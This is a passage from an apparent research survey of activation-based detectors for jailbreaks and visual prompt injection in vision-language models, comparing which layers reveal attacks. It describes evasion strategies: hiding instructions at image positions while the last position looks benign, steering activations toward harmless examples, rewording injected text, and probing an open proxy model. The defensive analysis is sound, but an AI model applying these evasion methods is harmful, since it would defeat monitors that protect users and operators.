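The undefended results also suggest that the search missed some attacks. Raising the limit cannot make the best attack weaker, yet the measured success rate fell from 82.7% to 68.2% as the limit grew. The adaptive results use the same jailbreak evaluation, so they may understate what a more careful attacker could do.

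Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed GTM for perturbations and did not test it on readable instructions. Masking 5% of an image's 1,024 vectors would hide 51 of them. If each vector covers 28 by 28 pixels, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the mask could hide a square about 200 pixels wide, which is smaller than many pop-ups. The mask could also remove words the user had asked the agent to read.

### Early and late layers

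The studies disagree about where in the language model the evidence of an attack is clearest. For images, full calibration of SALLIE selected the upper half of the layers for Gemma 3, the second quarter for Phi-3.5 and the last quarter for SmolVLM2. Jiang and colleagues found the refusal signal strongest in the middle layers. This signal peaked later for jailbreaks that included images, and jailbreaks with later peaks tended to succeed more often.

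Liang and colleagues could separate safe from unsafe inputs with more than 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, which they interpreted as an early representation of safety. However, the safe inputs were questions about ordinary scenes and the unsafe ones were requests for help with crimes, so they also differed in subject and style. A classifier could learn much of that difference from the vocabulary.

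A detector that reads later layers restricts an attacker in one respect. If every activation in the language model matched its value for a harmless input, the model would respond as it does to that input, and the attack would fail. An attacker has more freedom when attacking the vision encoder, because the encoder hasn't yet received the request.

But SALLIE and HiddenDetect read only the last position. The model can still use the image vectors and everything computed from them as it generates each further token. An attacker might therefore make the last position look ordinary, let the answer begin normally and keep the malicious instruction at the image positions. This resembles the attacks with a normal first word, which were the hardest for GTM's scoring method. A detector that covered all positions and kept running during generation would make such an attack harder, but it would need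 more computation and have more chances to raise a false alarm.

Later layers are in principle no harder to optimise against for an attacker with the model's weights, because gradients pass through the language model as well as the encoder. SALLIE's neighbour counts have no useful gradient, but the attacker could instead move the activations towards those of harmless examples. These examples come from published datasets, so the attacker could build a similar collection. Detectors that read language-model activations have also lost recall when researchers optimised inputs against them.

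Reading a model's later layers helps more against an attacker without the weights, who can run a public vision encoder but not a closed language model. Only the company that runs the closed model could use a detector that reads those layers, because its customers don't have access to the activations. Azov and colleagues suggest that customers could screen inputs with a separate open model. The attacker could then test attacks on that model, and might also find instructions that the closed model follows but the open one fails to read.

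Attackers who use readable text don't need gradients, because they can reword an instruction until it resembles a normal part of the task. A detector in the language model can resist this only if the hidden states for an injected instruction still differ from those for a user's instruction after the model starts treating the injected one as legitimate. If the model treats a sentence from a webpage as the user's request, its later layers may represent the two similarly.
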